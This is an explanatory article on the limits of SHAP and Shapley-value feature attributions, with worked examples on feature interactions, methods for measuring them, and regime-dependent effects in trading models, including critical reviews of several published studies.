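The case to explain is (1, 1), with an output of 1. The output stays at 1 as long as feature 1 does, whatever the value of feature 2. The average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 if only feature 1 is known and to 1.25 if only feature 2 is known. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions agree, and correlation does not cause the problem.

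Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous model of two real-valued features that has the same defect, with attributions of 0 and 0.5. The defect therefore doesn't require abrupt jumps in the output, which may be rare in real models.

A better defence of SHAP is that these numbers describe averages. Among all four combinations, those with feature 2 equal to 1 have a higher average output, 1.25 compared with 0.75 for the others. Feature 2 changes the output when feature 1 is 0, and the Shapley calculation includes those cases because it compares the output with a background that contains them. The attributions correctly account for the difference from the average, but someone who used them to choose which input to change would pick feature 2 and see no effect. Létoffé and colleagues think this second use is the one that matters to decision-makers, and call for reassessing the main conclusions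 of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

NeurIPS 2023 rejected their paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and the reviews are public. The group has since moved from refuting Shapley values to repairing them. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that the fault lies in the quantity that SHAP averages, and that the Shapley formula can be kept. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the uniqueness theorem behind SHAP leaves the choice of this quantity open.

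The corrected scores replace the expected output with a yes-or-no test. The value of a set of features is 1 if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current prediction, whatever values the other features take, and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, fixing feature 1 guarantees the prediction and fixing feature 2 doesn't, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. A feature scores zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set that guarantees the prediction. For models with continuous outputs, the user has to decide how large a change in the output counts as a different prediction.

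Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, their program for estimating the corrected scores, on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. They measured how far the two rankings of the top five features overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. When SHAP features were ranked by absolute value, the average overlap was 0.84 on the iris flower data, which has four features, and 0.69 on another small dataset. It was below 0.2 on four of the larger datasets and zero on the digits. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is therefore too strong for the smaller datasets. Low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things, and the choice between them depends on what the reader wants to know.

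The corrected scores don't show whether changing one feature alone would change the output. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 whenever at least one of its two features is 1, and the input is (1, 1). Either feature is enough to guarantee the output, so each gets a score of ½, yet changing just one of them has no effect. The scores also can't show direction. Fixing more features can never undo a guarantee, so no feature can have a negative score, and the scores don't distinguish a feature that pushes the output up from one that pushes it down.

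## Can attributions show that features act together?

Features can share the credit for an output in very different ways. Suppose a model has two features that are each 0 or 1, and we want to explain its output at (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0). The table gives the output of four such models when neither, one or both features have changed from baseline to input.

| Model | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Attributions | Interaction |
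| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |

The AND model outputs 1 only if both features are 1, so in the Shapley calculation the feature that changes second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. In the OR model, one feature is enough, so the feature that changes first gets all the credit, and each feature again averages ½. A model that averages the two features also has attributions of ½ and ½. But setting one feature back to 0 would lower the output to 0 in the AND model and to ½ in the averaging model, and would not change it in the OR model.

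"Exclusive or" outputs 1 if exactly one of its two features is 1. Starting from an output of 0, changing one feature raises the output to 1, and then changing the other returns it to 0. Both attributions are therefore 0, even though changing either feature alone would flip the output.

The last column is the pairwise interaction:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$$

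The interaction between two features is the effect of the first when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. Swapping the two features gives the same number. The interaction is zero when the features' combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects, positive when it is larger, and negative when it is smaller.

The same ambiguity arises with the credit score. Lender A gives the average applicant a score of −2 and our applicant, who has an income of 4 and a debt ratio of 0.2, a score of 2. Suppose Lender D gives these two people the same scores but values income more when debts are low. It gives −3 to someone with an income of 4 and an average debt ratio, and 5 to someone with an average income and a debt ratio of 0.2. Income then contributes −1 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, while the debt ratio contributes +7 if it comes first and +5 if it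 comes second. The averages are −2 and +6, the same as for Lender A, but the interaction is 2 − (−3) − 5 + (−2) = −2, whereas Lender A's is 0. If our applicant's income rose from 4 to 5, Lender A would add 2 points and Lender D would add 3.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the general formula behind these examples. Any model's output splits into separate effects of single features, $f_i$, plus interactions of pairs, $f_{ij}$, of triples, $f_{ijk}$, and so on. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

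$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \cdots + \frac{1}{d} f_{1 \ldots d}$$

The features in an interaction share it equally. In the exclusive-or model, each feature gets 1 for its separate effect and −1 for its half of the −2 interaction, so its total is 0. Someone who sees only the total can't recover the parts. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) makes the same point about Integrated Gradients.

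Interactions cause vertical spread in a dependence plot because, under the same formula, each dot includes shares of the feature's interactions with that person's other features. Measuring those interactions requires a separate calculation.

### Measuring interactions across a dataset

The oldest of the standard tools is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It uses partial dependence, the model's average output after someone sets a feature to a chosen value in every case and leaves the other features alone. Write $F_j$ for the partial dependence on feature $j$ and $F_{jk}$ for the partial dependence on two features together, with each shifted to average zero. If the two features don't interact, $F_{jk}$ equals $F_j + F_k$. The statistic measures how far this fails:

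$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{\text{cases}} \big(F_{jk} - F_j - F_k\big)^2}{\sum_{\text{cases}} F_{jk}^2}$$

The squared H-statistic, $H^2$, is the fraction of the variation in two features' joint effect that their separate effects leave unexplained. If all four combinations of two binary features are equally likely, $H^2$ is 1 for XOR and ⅓ for both AND and OR. Squaring removes the sign of the interaction, so the H-statistic can't distinguish cases where both features are required, as in AND, from cases where either is enough, as in OR.

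A large $H^2$ also doesn't mean that the interaction matters much to the predictions, because the denominator covers only this pair's joint effect. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model's output instead to find influential interactions.

They also warn that an accurate model can contain strong interactions that weren't in the process that generated the data. When two features are highly correlated, the model can fit a curved effect of one feature equally well with a combination of both. To judge whether an observed $H^2$ is larger than chance would produce, they generate artificial datasets with no interactions, train a new model on each, and compare the results. This check matters to someone who wants to learn about the world, but interactions that a lender's model picked up by accident still matter to its auditor because they affect applicants.

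### Measuring interactions in one prediction

Unlike the H-statistic, which describes a whole dataset, SHAP interaction values describe a single case. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) defined them. They replace the list of attributions with a square table. Each off-diagonal cell holds half of the interaction between two features. Each diagonal cell holds a feature's main effect, which is its SHAP value minus the other cells in its row. For Lender D, the main effects are −1 for income and +7 for the debt ratio, and the other two cells hold −1 each. The rows add up to the two features' SHAP values, −2 and +6.

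In a model that uses blood pressure and age, the method separated out a strong interaction between the two. Once the interactions were removed, the dependence plot for blood pressure had very little vertical spread. The calculation is fast for tree ensembles. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes how the software computes a feature's SHAP values once with another feature present and once with it absent, takes the difference, and repeats this for each feature.

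With three or more features, the interaction of a pair can depend on which other features are present, so a method has to average over these contexts, and different averages can give quite different results. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) consider a majority vote of three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. If the third feature is absent, the interaction of the other two is +1, because both are needed. If it is present, their interaction is −1, because either one is enough. The index behind SHAP interaction values weights these contexts equally and gives zero for every pair, even though the model's output depends on combinations of features.

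Their alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index, gives more weight to contexts with few other features present. Each pair in the majority vote then gets ⅓ and each single feature gets 0. The index is complete, so the scores for single features and pairs together sum to 1 here.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the weighted linear fit that returns Shapley values. Like LIME's linear surrogates, that fit can't express interactions because it has no terms for pairs of features. Faith-Shap adds terms for pairs, or for larger groups up to a chosen size, and finds the best fit under the same weights.

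Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a task for 11 people. One person alone achieves nothing. A larger group achieves 1 unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, since any two people may fail to cooperate. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair an interaction of +0.1, while Faith-Shap gives −0.091. The signs differ because the indices put different weights on the groups a pair could join. If nobody else is present, the pair's interaction is +1.9, because neither person could do anything alone. It is −1.1 if one other person is present and −0.1 if two or more are. The case with nobody else present gets 2/11 of the weight in Shapley–Taylor but only 1/22 in Faith-Shap.

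Tsai and colleagues regard the negative sign as correct, since people get in each other's way in all but the smallest groups. But someone deciding whether to hire the first two people would care about how those two work together with no one else in the room. Even the sign of the interaction between two features can therefore depend on the index, so a reader needs to know which index the software used.

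### How large a group the explanation has to cover

Bordt and von Luxburg connect these indices to generalized additive models. A model of order $n$ is a sum of functions that each use at most $n$ features. At order 1, it adds up a separate curve for each feature, and at order 2 it can also include a surface for each pair. Their n-Shapley values are a sequence of explanations that starts with ordinary Shapley values at $n = 1$, reaches SHAP interaction values at $n = 2$, and ends with a separate term for every possible group of features.

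They prove that if a model is additive of order $n$, then n-Shapley values of the same order recover its component functions exactly. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap of order $n$ do too, so all three agree. Ordinary SHAP therefore fully describes any model without interactions, even if its individual effects are nonlinear, and pairwise indices fully describe any model whose interactions involve at most two features. The methods disagree over the majority vote and the 11-person task because those models contain interactions among three or more features.

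This result holds for marginal SHAP. For conditional SHAP, it also requires the features to be independent, because the conditional version counts correlation between features as interaction. Lender A's rule has no interaction, but with the correlated incomes and debts from the earlier conditional SHAP example, the expected score is −7 given only income and 6 given only the debt ratio. The interaction formula then gives 2 − (−7) − 6 + (−2) = 1.

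In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove a strict converse for the conditional version. SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a class of models correctly only if none of the models has any interactions, and Faith-Shap values of order $k$ are enough only if none has interactions among more than $k$ features. From this they propose a practical check, that SHAP is generally trustworthy for a task if an additive model, which has no interactions, can match a complex model's accuracy or reproduce its predictions. Reproducing the predictions is the safer test, because two equally accurate models can work differently. In their experiments, additive models did much worse than complex models at classifying images of birds.

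Models trained on tabular data can also rely on interactions among many features at once. Bordt and von Luxburg found this in a random forest trained to predict income from US census data. A pairwise explanation of such a model includes the effects of these larger interactions in its scores for pairs and single features.

### The cost of computing interactions

Computing exact interactions, like computing exact Shapley values, generally requires $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets of features, or 1,024 subsets for 10 features and about a billion for 30. Each value is an average over background cases, which adds sampling error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested how well interactions can be estimated from samples, using checkerboard functions, whose output depends only on one interaction among a fixed number of features. With enough samples, they could estimate an interaction of three features precisely.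 They could detect an interaction of seven, but measuring it precisely would have required too many samples to be practical. With too few samples, the estimates showed false interactions among smaller groups of features.

One shortcut is to look for interactions only among features that seem important. Dhamdhere and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to choose such words for a network that scores the sentiment of film reviews. In a review saying that fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", an interaction that captured the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in the score. However, this filter can discard features that interact strongly but have zero attributions, like those in the exclusive-or model.

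Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, screens features by how strongly each one interacts with all the others taken together, so the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of features. In tests with five interacting pairs hidden among up to 200 features, all ten interacting features ranked in the top 12. Identifying which features interacted with each other was harder. With 200 features, the method found about 61% of the pairs.

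For most users, the practical option is shapiq, a software library that computes these indices for any model. It computes them exactly for tree ensembles and approximates them for other models by sampling subsets or fitting regressions. For language models, where each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a feature, Oh points to ProxySPEX, a 2025 method that searches for a small set of important interactions.

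### Directed interactions

The indices described so far give each pair of features a single number, with no direction. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) measure how much feature $j$ changes the attribution of feature $i$, which may differ from how much $i$ changes the attribution of $j$. They keep feature $i$ present, switch the other features between their baseline and input values, and recompute the attribution of $i$ each time. The directed interaction from $j$ to $i$ is $j$'s Shapley value in this calculation. The directed interactions into $i$, plus the attribution $i$ gets when it is the only feature present, add up to the original attribution of $i$.

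One example is $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$ with a baseline of zero. With Integrated Gradients as the underlying method, one third of the joint term $x_1 x_2^2$ goes to the effect of $x_2$ on the attribution of $x_1$, and two thirds go to the effect of $x_1$ on the attribution of $x_2$. With the Shapley value, each direction gets half. The Shapley version is always symmetric, and its two directions add up to the pairwise Shapley–Taylor index. The direction therefore depends partly on how the chosen attribution method divides a joint effect, so it isn't a causal direction inside the model.

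The construction does avoid a problem with an older approach, which applies an attribution method to its own output. Butler and colleagues developed this approach for Integrated Gradients. In a model of Taipei house prices, they found that distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude acted jointly. But in the example above, applying Integrated Gradients twice assigns four ninths of the joint term to $x_2$ alone, although $x_2$ does nothing without $x_1$. The directed version correctly gives $x_2$ no effect of its own.

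Baniecki and colleagues also applied their method to Google's language model Gemma 3, on top of an attribution method that traces the output back through the network to the input tokens. They computed the values exactly when there were fewer than 20 inputs and used shapiq's approximations for longer prompts. In a prompt about a chest scan, the presence of "embolism" increased the attribution of "pulmonary", whereas removing "pulmonary" would have increased the attribution of "embolism". They describe this part of their work as a qualitative showcase based on a few prompts, so it does not establish how faithful such values are for language models in general.

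### Different mechanisms with the same interaction

The size and sign of an interaction don't determine how the features work together. Oh compares the OR model at (1, 1) with the AND model at (1, 0), using a background in which all four combinations are equally likely. For OR, the average output is ¾, and it rises to 1 once either feature is known, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + ¾ = −¼. For AND, the average output is ¼. It rises to ½ if only the first feature is known and falls to 0 if only the second is, so the interaction is again −¼ (0 − ½ − 0 + ¼).

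In the OR case, the second feature is a substitute for the first. In the AND case, the second feature is 0, which prevents the first from affecting the output. The first feature's attribution is ⅛ in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Directed interactions based on Shapley values don't either, since they are −⅛ in each direction in both cases.

Oh's method separates the two cases by running the model on four hybrid inputs for each feature and each background case:

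- the case to explain;
- the same case with this feature replaced by its background value;
- the background case with only this feature taken from the case to explain;
- the background case itself.

A feature's effect in context is the model's output with all features minus its output with all features except this one. Its standalone effect is the output with only this feature minus the output with none. Subtracting the standalone effect from the effect in context gives the feature's interaction with all the others. The effect of the other features without this one is the output with only those features minus the output with none.

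| First feature | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone effect | +¼ | +¼ |
| Effect in context | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −¼ | −¼ |
| Effect of the remaining features | +¼ | −¼ |
| Label | Redundant | Gated |

Only the effect of the remaining features differs. In the OR case, the second feature makes up for the lost effect by raising the output, while in the AND case it lowers the output.

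Oh uses these averages to assign each feature one of six labels. A feature is inactive if it has no effect large enough to matter, and standalone if its effect is about the same in context as alone. It is amplified if the context strengthens its effect, and reversed if the context reverses the effect's direction. If the context weakens the effect, the feature is redundant when the remaining features reproduce at least half of what was lost, and gated otherwise. The user must choose the smallest effect that matters, and this choice can change the labels considerably.

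On models trained on synthetic data, the sign and size of existing interaction values identified amplified, reversed and standalone features almost perfectly but never distinguished redundant features from gated ones. Oh's labels were right for about three quarters of the redundant and gated cases, and for 86–88% of all cases. Applying the same rules to pairwise n-Shapley values, with the summed attributions of the other features added, gave the right label in 88–91% of all cases. So a full set of Shapley quantities contains much of the information that the interaction values lack, and Oh's contribution is mainly a rule for combining those quantities.

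Established indices were also slightly better at finding which features interact. Oh ranked all feature pairs by interaction strength and measured what share of the truly interacting pairs were at the top. The new method scored 86–91%, and the established indices for single predictions scored 91–95%.

Oh trained random forests on real data about medical insurance, wine, Californian housing and bicycle rentals, and kept only features with a clear, active label in a given case. Between 45% and 57% of the pairs with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. Most pairs matched a feature in one case with the same or a different feature in another case. For instance, alcohol content had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but was labelled standalone for one and amplified for the other. Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand a model.

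In the insurance model, smoking had the largest effect on predicted medical charges, and its interaction component changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. The interaction added about $7,200 on average for the seven smokers in the sample at or above 30, and subtracted about $8,800 for those below 30. Smoking still raised predicted charges in the lighter group, because its standalone effect was about $18,800. The total effect was roughly $26,000 in the heavier group and $10,000 in the lighter one. To check the results, Oh switched each person's smoking status in the model while keeping everything else the same. The resulting changes in predicted charges had a correlation of 0.96 with the effects in context.

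## Can attributions show that a feature's effect depends on conditions, as in trading?

Suppose a trading model responds to momentum, meaning a stock's recent return, in opposite ways in two regimes, calm and stressed markets. It forecasts the stock's next return by the rule

forecast = momentum × slope,

where the slope is 1 on calm days and −0.5 on stressed days. Nine days in ten are calm. Momentum averages 0 and is independent of the regime, so the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP agree. The average slope is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85, and the average forecast is 0.

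On a stressed day with a momentum of 2, the forecast is −1. If momentum comes first in the Shapley calculation, the expected forecast rises from 0 to 2 × 0.85 = 1.7, because the regime is still unknown and most days are calm. Adding the information that the day is stressed then lowers it to −1. If the regime comes first, the expected forecast stays at 0, because momentum still averages 0, and adding momentum then lowers it to −1. Averaging the contributions from the two orders gives +0.35 for momentum (from +1.7 and −1) and −1.35 for the regime (from −2.7 and 0).

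| Momentum of 2 | Calm day | Stressed day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | 2 | −1 |
| Attribution of momentum | +1.85 | +0.35 |
| Attribution of the regime | +0.15 | −1.35 |
| Effect of one more unit of momentum | +1 | −0.5 |

Momentum has a positive attribution on both days, although on the stressed day more momentum would lower the forecast. For any momentum $m$, the attribution is

$$\phi_{\text{momentum}} = m \cdot \frac{s + \bar{s}}{2}$$

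where $s$ is the slope in today's regime and $\bar{s}$ is the average slope over the background. SHAP in effect uses a slope halfway between the two. This gives 0.925 on calm days and 0.175 on stressed days, and neither is the slope that the model applies.

### What the standard plots show

On the stressed day, a momentum of 4 would have lowered the forecast to −2 while raising momentum's attribution to +0.7. A reader of that day's waterfall plot, which has a short red bar for momentum and a long blue one for the regime, would instead gather that momentum raised the forecast and that stress outweighed it.

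The beeswarm plot looks even clearer, because the attribution is a positive multiple of momentum in both regimes. All the high-momentum dots are therefore on the right of the row and all the low-momentum dots are on the left. The regime determines whether momentum raises or lowers the forecast, but its bar in the bar chart is less than a sixth as long as momentum's because stressed days are rare.

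A dependence plot with the dots coloured by regime does better, but can still mislead. It has two rising lines, with slopes of 0.925 and 0.175. The difference between them correctly indicates an interaction, but someone who reads the slopes literally will conclude that stress weakens the effect of momentum, when stress actually reverses that effect.

The partial dependence curve averages over all days and is a rising line with a slope of 0.85, which is the correct average but not the slope on any actual day. The plain gradient gives the correct slope of −0.5 on the stressed day. SHAP interaction values also show the negative effect, because momentum's separate effect of 1.7 and the interaction of −2.7 add up to −1.

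### The choice of background days

So far the background has included all days. An analyst could instead compare the stressed day only with calm days, or only with other stressed days.

| Background | Attribution of momentum | Attribution of the regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All days | +0.35 | −1.35 |
| Calm days | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Stressed days | −1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model, day and forecast. When the background contains only stressed days, the regime no longer varies, so momentum accounts for the whole forecast and its attribution has the same sign as its effect. This works well if the analyst already knows which days to separate.

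It also means that attributions can change sign when the model has not changed. In this example, momentum's attribution on a stressed day turns negative once stressed days make up more than a third of the background. If a fund recomputes its background from recent data after a long crisis, its reports may appear to show that the model's use of momentum has changed, when it may have been the same all along.

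### Searching a model for regimes

Usually nobody knows in advance where a model's behaviour changes. One way to find out is to plot individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show each case separately instead of averaging the cases as partial dependence does. Here, each curve shows how the forecast for a real day changes as momentum varies and the day's other inputs stay fixed. The toy model produces only rising lines with a slope of 1 and falling lines with a slope of −0.5, so the reversal is obvious. In a model with dozens of inputs, the curves are hard to tell apart, and the plot doesn't identify which input separates the rising curves from the falling ones.

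Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, automate the search. They first shift each ICE curve so that its own average is zero, which removes differences in level and leaves only differences in shape. They then split the cases into regions, as a decision tree does, choosing at each step the feature and threshold that make the curves within each region most alike. The loss for a region $R$ is

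$$L(R) = \sum_{k}\sum_{i \in R}\big(c_i(x_k) - \bar{c}_R(x_k)\big)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the shifted curve for case $i$, $\bar{c}_R$ is the average curve in the region, and $x_k$ runs over a grid of values for the feature of interest. They prove that this loss depends only on the feature's interactions, so a feature with a strong but constant effect adds nothing to it.

In a ten-day example from the toy model, nine days are calm and one is stressed. At a momentum of 2, the curves have a height of 2 on the calm days and −1 on the stressed day, so their average is 1.7. The squared distances from this average add up to 9 × 0.09 + 7.29 = 8.1. Splitting the days by regime reduces this sum to zero, because the curves within each group are identical. Splitting them by something irrelevant, such as the day of the week, would generally leave most of the sum.

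Herbinger and her co-authors tested REPID on a random forest trained on 500 simulated cases, in which the slope of one feature is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on two other features. REPID's first split used the feature with the larger influence on the slope and removed 83.5% of the loss. Two further splits on the other feature removed another 14%. In the formula that generated the data, those two features account for 80% and 20% of the variation in slope, so REPID recovered the structure well.

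REPID gave a less complete result on real data. For a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, it split the effect of age by sex, passenger class, fare and port of embarkation. Among men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival fell steeply from birth until the age of 20 to 30. Women who were in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare had a high predicted chance of survival at any age. These regions removed 64% of the loss, so over a third of the variation between the curves remained within them.

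REPID finds regions for one feature at a time, and another feature may need different ones. GADGET, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, looks for regions that suit several features together. Its loss has the same form, summed over all the features of interest. In one simulation, a feature had a slope of +3 when a second feature was positive and −3 otherwise. A small neural network trained on 500 cases predicted new ones with an $R^2$ of 0.94, meaning that it accounted for 94% of the variation in the outcome. The first feature's partial dependence curve was almost flat, which would suggest that the feature had no influence. GADGET split the data once, close to zero on the second feature, and this removed nearly all the variation between the curves.

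GADGET can also work with SHAP attributions. In the toy model, the SHAP slopes are 0.925 in one regime and 0.175 in the other. Both are wrong, but they differ, so a search can find the split. If the analyst then recomputes the attributions using each region as its own background, the slopes become the correct ones, 1 and −0.5.

GADGET can also use accumulated local effects. Partial dependence and ICE curves, like marginal SHAP, may require running the model on unrealistic inputs. Accumulated local effects mostly avoid this by dividing the feature's range into short intervals. Using only the cases in each interval, the method changes the feature from the interval's lower end to its upper end and averages the change in output. Adding up these average changes gives a curve, which still averages over regimes and has the same slope of 0.85 in the toy model.

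Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, start from disagreement between explanations. On the stressed day, momentum contributes 1.7 when it is the only known feature and −1 when it comes last, after the regime. The first number leaves out the interaction, the second includes all of it, and the Shapley value of 0.35 includes half. When a feature has no interactions, all three are equal. GRANITE therefore looks for regions $R_1, \ldots, R_K$ in which two chosen explanations, $\phi$ and $\psi$, agree as closely as possible:

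$$\min_{R_1, \ldots, R_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{x \in R_k}\Big[\sum_i \ell\big(\phi_i(x) - \psi_i(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty such as the square of the difference. REPID and GADGET are special cases. GRANITE can also compare marginal and conditional explanations, in which case it looks for regions where the features depend less on one another.

For a gradient-boosted tree model of hourly rentals in Washington's bike-share scheme, splitting the data by working day and time of day separated the commuting peaks on working days from the afternoon peak on days off. On held-out data, the disagreement between ICE curves and partial dependence fell to 30% of its original level with one level of splits, 12% with two and 4% with three.

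Such figures don't prove that a model has distinct regimes. Suppose the slope of momentum fell steadily as volatility rose, with all levels of volatility equally common. There would be no regimes, but splitting at the midpoint would still cut the squared disagreement to 25%, and halving the regions twice more would cut it to 6% and then 2%. To tell a switch from a gradual change, an analyst has to look at the curves within the regions. The GRANITE paper acknowledges that the method works best when effects change abruptly, and that smooth changes may require many regions.

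Rare regimes are a practical problem for all these methods. A year has about 250 trading days, of which 25 would be stressed in the toy model. The *Titanic* analysis required at least 30 cases per region, and a search with that minimum could not isolate the stressed days in one year of data. The methods can also split only on features they are given. If these don't include a measure of market stress, the methods may find a proxy for it or nothing.

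### Separate models for separate markets

Studies of trading models often report different attributions in different market regimes. This may be because a single model responds differently to the same input in each regime, as the toy model does. The researchers may also have fitted a separate model for each regime. Or the model's response may stay the same, and the attributions may differ because the inputs or the background data changed.

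In a linear model, a feature's attributions can differ greatly between market conditions just because its values do. If momentum is typically 1 away from its average on calm days and 3 away on stressed days, its average absolute attribution will be three times as large on stressed days, even though its coefficient is the same. Separate bar charts for calm and stressed days would make the model appear to rely more on momentum under stress.

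*RegimeFolio* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for choosing stock portfolios that uses separate models for each combination of sector and volatility regime. The models, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, were trained to forecast the next day's return. The data covered 34 large US companies from seven sectors between 2020 and 2024. The researchers classified each day as a low, medium or high volatility regime using the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the US stock market. The cut-offs were the 33rd and 67th percentiles of the previous 252 trading days, so they used only information available at the time.

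The importance score of momentum indicators was 0.342 in low volatility, 0.198 in medium and 0.087 in high, while that of volatility measures rose from 0.089 to 0.456. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as economically sensible, since trends persist in quiet markets and risk dominates in a crisis. But the scores for each regime come from a different model, fitted on different days, with inputs rescaled separately. Isolating the difference between the models would require running the low-volatility and high-volatility models on the same inputs and measuring their attributions against the same background.

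These scores also have no sign. Suppose we split the toy model into a calm model and a stressed model, each with its own background. Momentum's effect reverses in the stressed model, but its average absolute attribution is half as large, which would look like a weaker signal. The fall from 0.342 to 0.087 could therefore mean that momentum has a smaller effect in the same direction or an effect in the opposite direction.

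RegimeFolio's forecasting record is hard to judge. Its average error was 0.41 percentage points a day, which is remarkably small given that individual stocks often move by 1% or more. Its headline return of 137%, against 74% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies, covers 2020 to 2024. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on data from 2020 to 2023 and describe only 2024 as the test period, so most of that return comes from the training years.

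Oad, Pathak and colleagues (2025) trained KASPER, a stock-forecasting network that learns the regimes itself, on Yahoo Finance data from 2018 to 2023. One layer assigns each day to one of three regimes, and a second layer forecasts the next day's return using separate parameters for each regime. The researchers estimated Shapley values by random sampling and summarised each regime by its three most important features.

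The three regimes do not correspond to rising and falling markets. Days that the model confidently classed as bullish made up between 6.3% and 7.3% of the sample in each regime. It is also unclear whether the regimes differ much in what drives the forecasts, because the spread between opening and closing prices contributed the most in all three, at 88.9%, 83.6% and 89.4% of the total.

Another part of the analysis differs, reporting "balanced contributions" in the first regime, with attributions of 0.016 for the open–close spread and 0.011 for the spread between the day's high and low. The open–close spread therefore accounts for at most about 60% of the total. Its attribution rises to 0.039 in the second regime and 0.083 in the third. This fivefold increase could mean that the network responds more strongly to the open–close spread in the third regime, or that the spread was wider on those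 days.

KASPER's reported accuracy raises a more basic doubt. Its $R^2$ of 0.89 for next-day returns and Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility) of 12 are far higher than one would expect from forecasts based on past daily prices. If the open–close spread had accidentally come from the day being forecast, that would explain both the accuracy and the spread's dominance, because most of a day's return usually comes between the open and the close. Oad and colleagues describe precautions against using future data, so this is only a possibility. But if it did happen, the attributions could describe the network perfectly and still give a trader no useful information about the market.

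### One model across market conditions

Using a single model removes one source of confusion, but the regimes must still be defined sensibly. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) trained one recurrent neural network on daily S&P 500 data from 2005 to 2024. The network forecast the next day's return from 20 days of eleven variables, including prices, trading volume, moving averages, the VIX, oil and gold. Their method groups variables that depend on each other, divides each group's history where its statistical behaviour shifts, and calculates a Shapley value for each block.

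A case counted as "high volatility" if the next day's return was at least 3% in either direction, and as "stable" if it was below 0.2%. These labels sort forecasts by what happened afterwards, so the network could not have used them to decide how to treat its inputs.

The comparison also rests on one 20-day window for each label. The block of recent moving averages had the largest attribution in both windows, at −0.009 in the high-volatility window, which preceded a 3.63% fall in April 2022, and −0.008 in the stable one. The second largest was the dollar and oil (−0.006) in the high-volatility window and price levels (+0.006) in the stable one. Kim and Park see this as a "regime-dependent shift in the model's information sources". Two windows can't establish such a shift, because two stable windows might differ just as much.

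There is better evidence that the attributions identify inputs the network uses. When Kim and Park replaced the highest-ranked inputs with their averages, forecast errors grew more than when they did the same with the rankings from any of five rival methods. However, the network's typical error was 1.4 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the index's daily returns over these two decades was a little over 1 point. The network may therefore have had little or no skill at forecasting, in which case faithful attributions would explain how it arrived at poor forecasts.

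A study of individual trades gives stronger evidence that one model changes its response. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, Naviglio and Lillo (2026) used the same neural network design for ten Nasdaq stocks in June 2024. The network predicted the next trade's price change and signed volume (positive for purchases, negative for sales) from those of the last 20 trades. They trained on the first half of the data and tested on the second.

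The condition here is whether the previous trade moved the price, which is one of the network's inputs. If it didn't, the network forecasts that the price will continue in the direction of past orders, rising after buying. The forecast is weaker or reversed if the previous trade did move the price.

The SHAP attributions have much the same pattern as those in the toy model. Past volume's attribution has the same sign as the volume itself, as momentum's does in the toy model. The past price change's attribution depends on the direction of the previous order, just as the sign of the toy regime's attribution depends on momentum. Someone who looked only at the volume row of a beeswarm plot would miss the reversal.

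Surprisingly, Naviglio and Lillo found that the attribution of volume hardly depended on the past price change. Exact Shapley values split an interaction between two features equally, so if the attribution of the past price change varies with volume, the attribution of volume should also vary with the past price change. DeepExplainer, the software they used, computes a fast approximation that may divide the interaction differently, or the variation may be small compared with volume's separate effect.

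The researchers also checked the attributions by plotting the network's forecasts against the latest price change and volume, and they found a similar pattern in simple averages of the market data. They then wrote a short formula in which the effect of volume levels off and a correction depends on the last price change. It forecast better than a linear model and about as well as the network. These checks support a claim about the market, which the attributions alone could not support.

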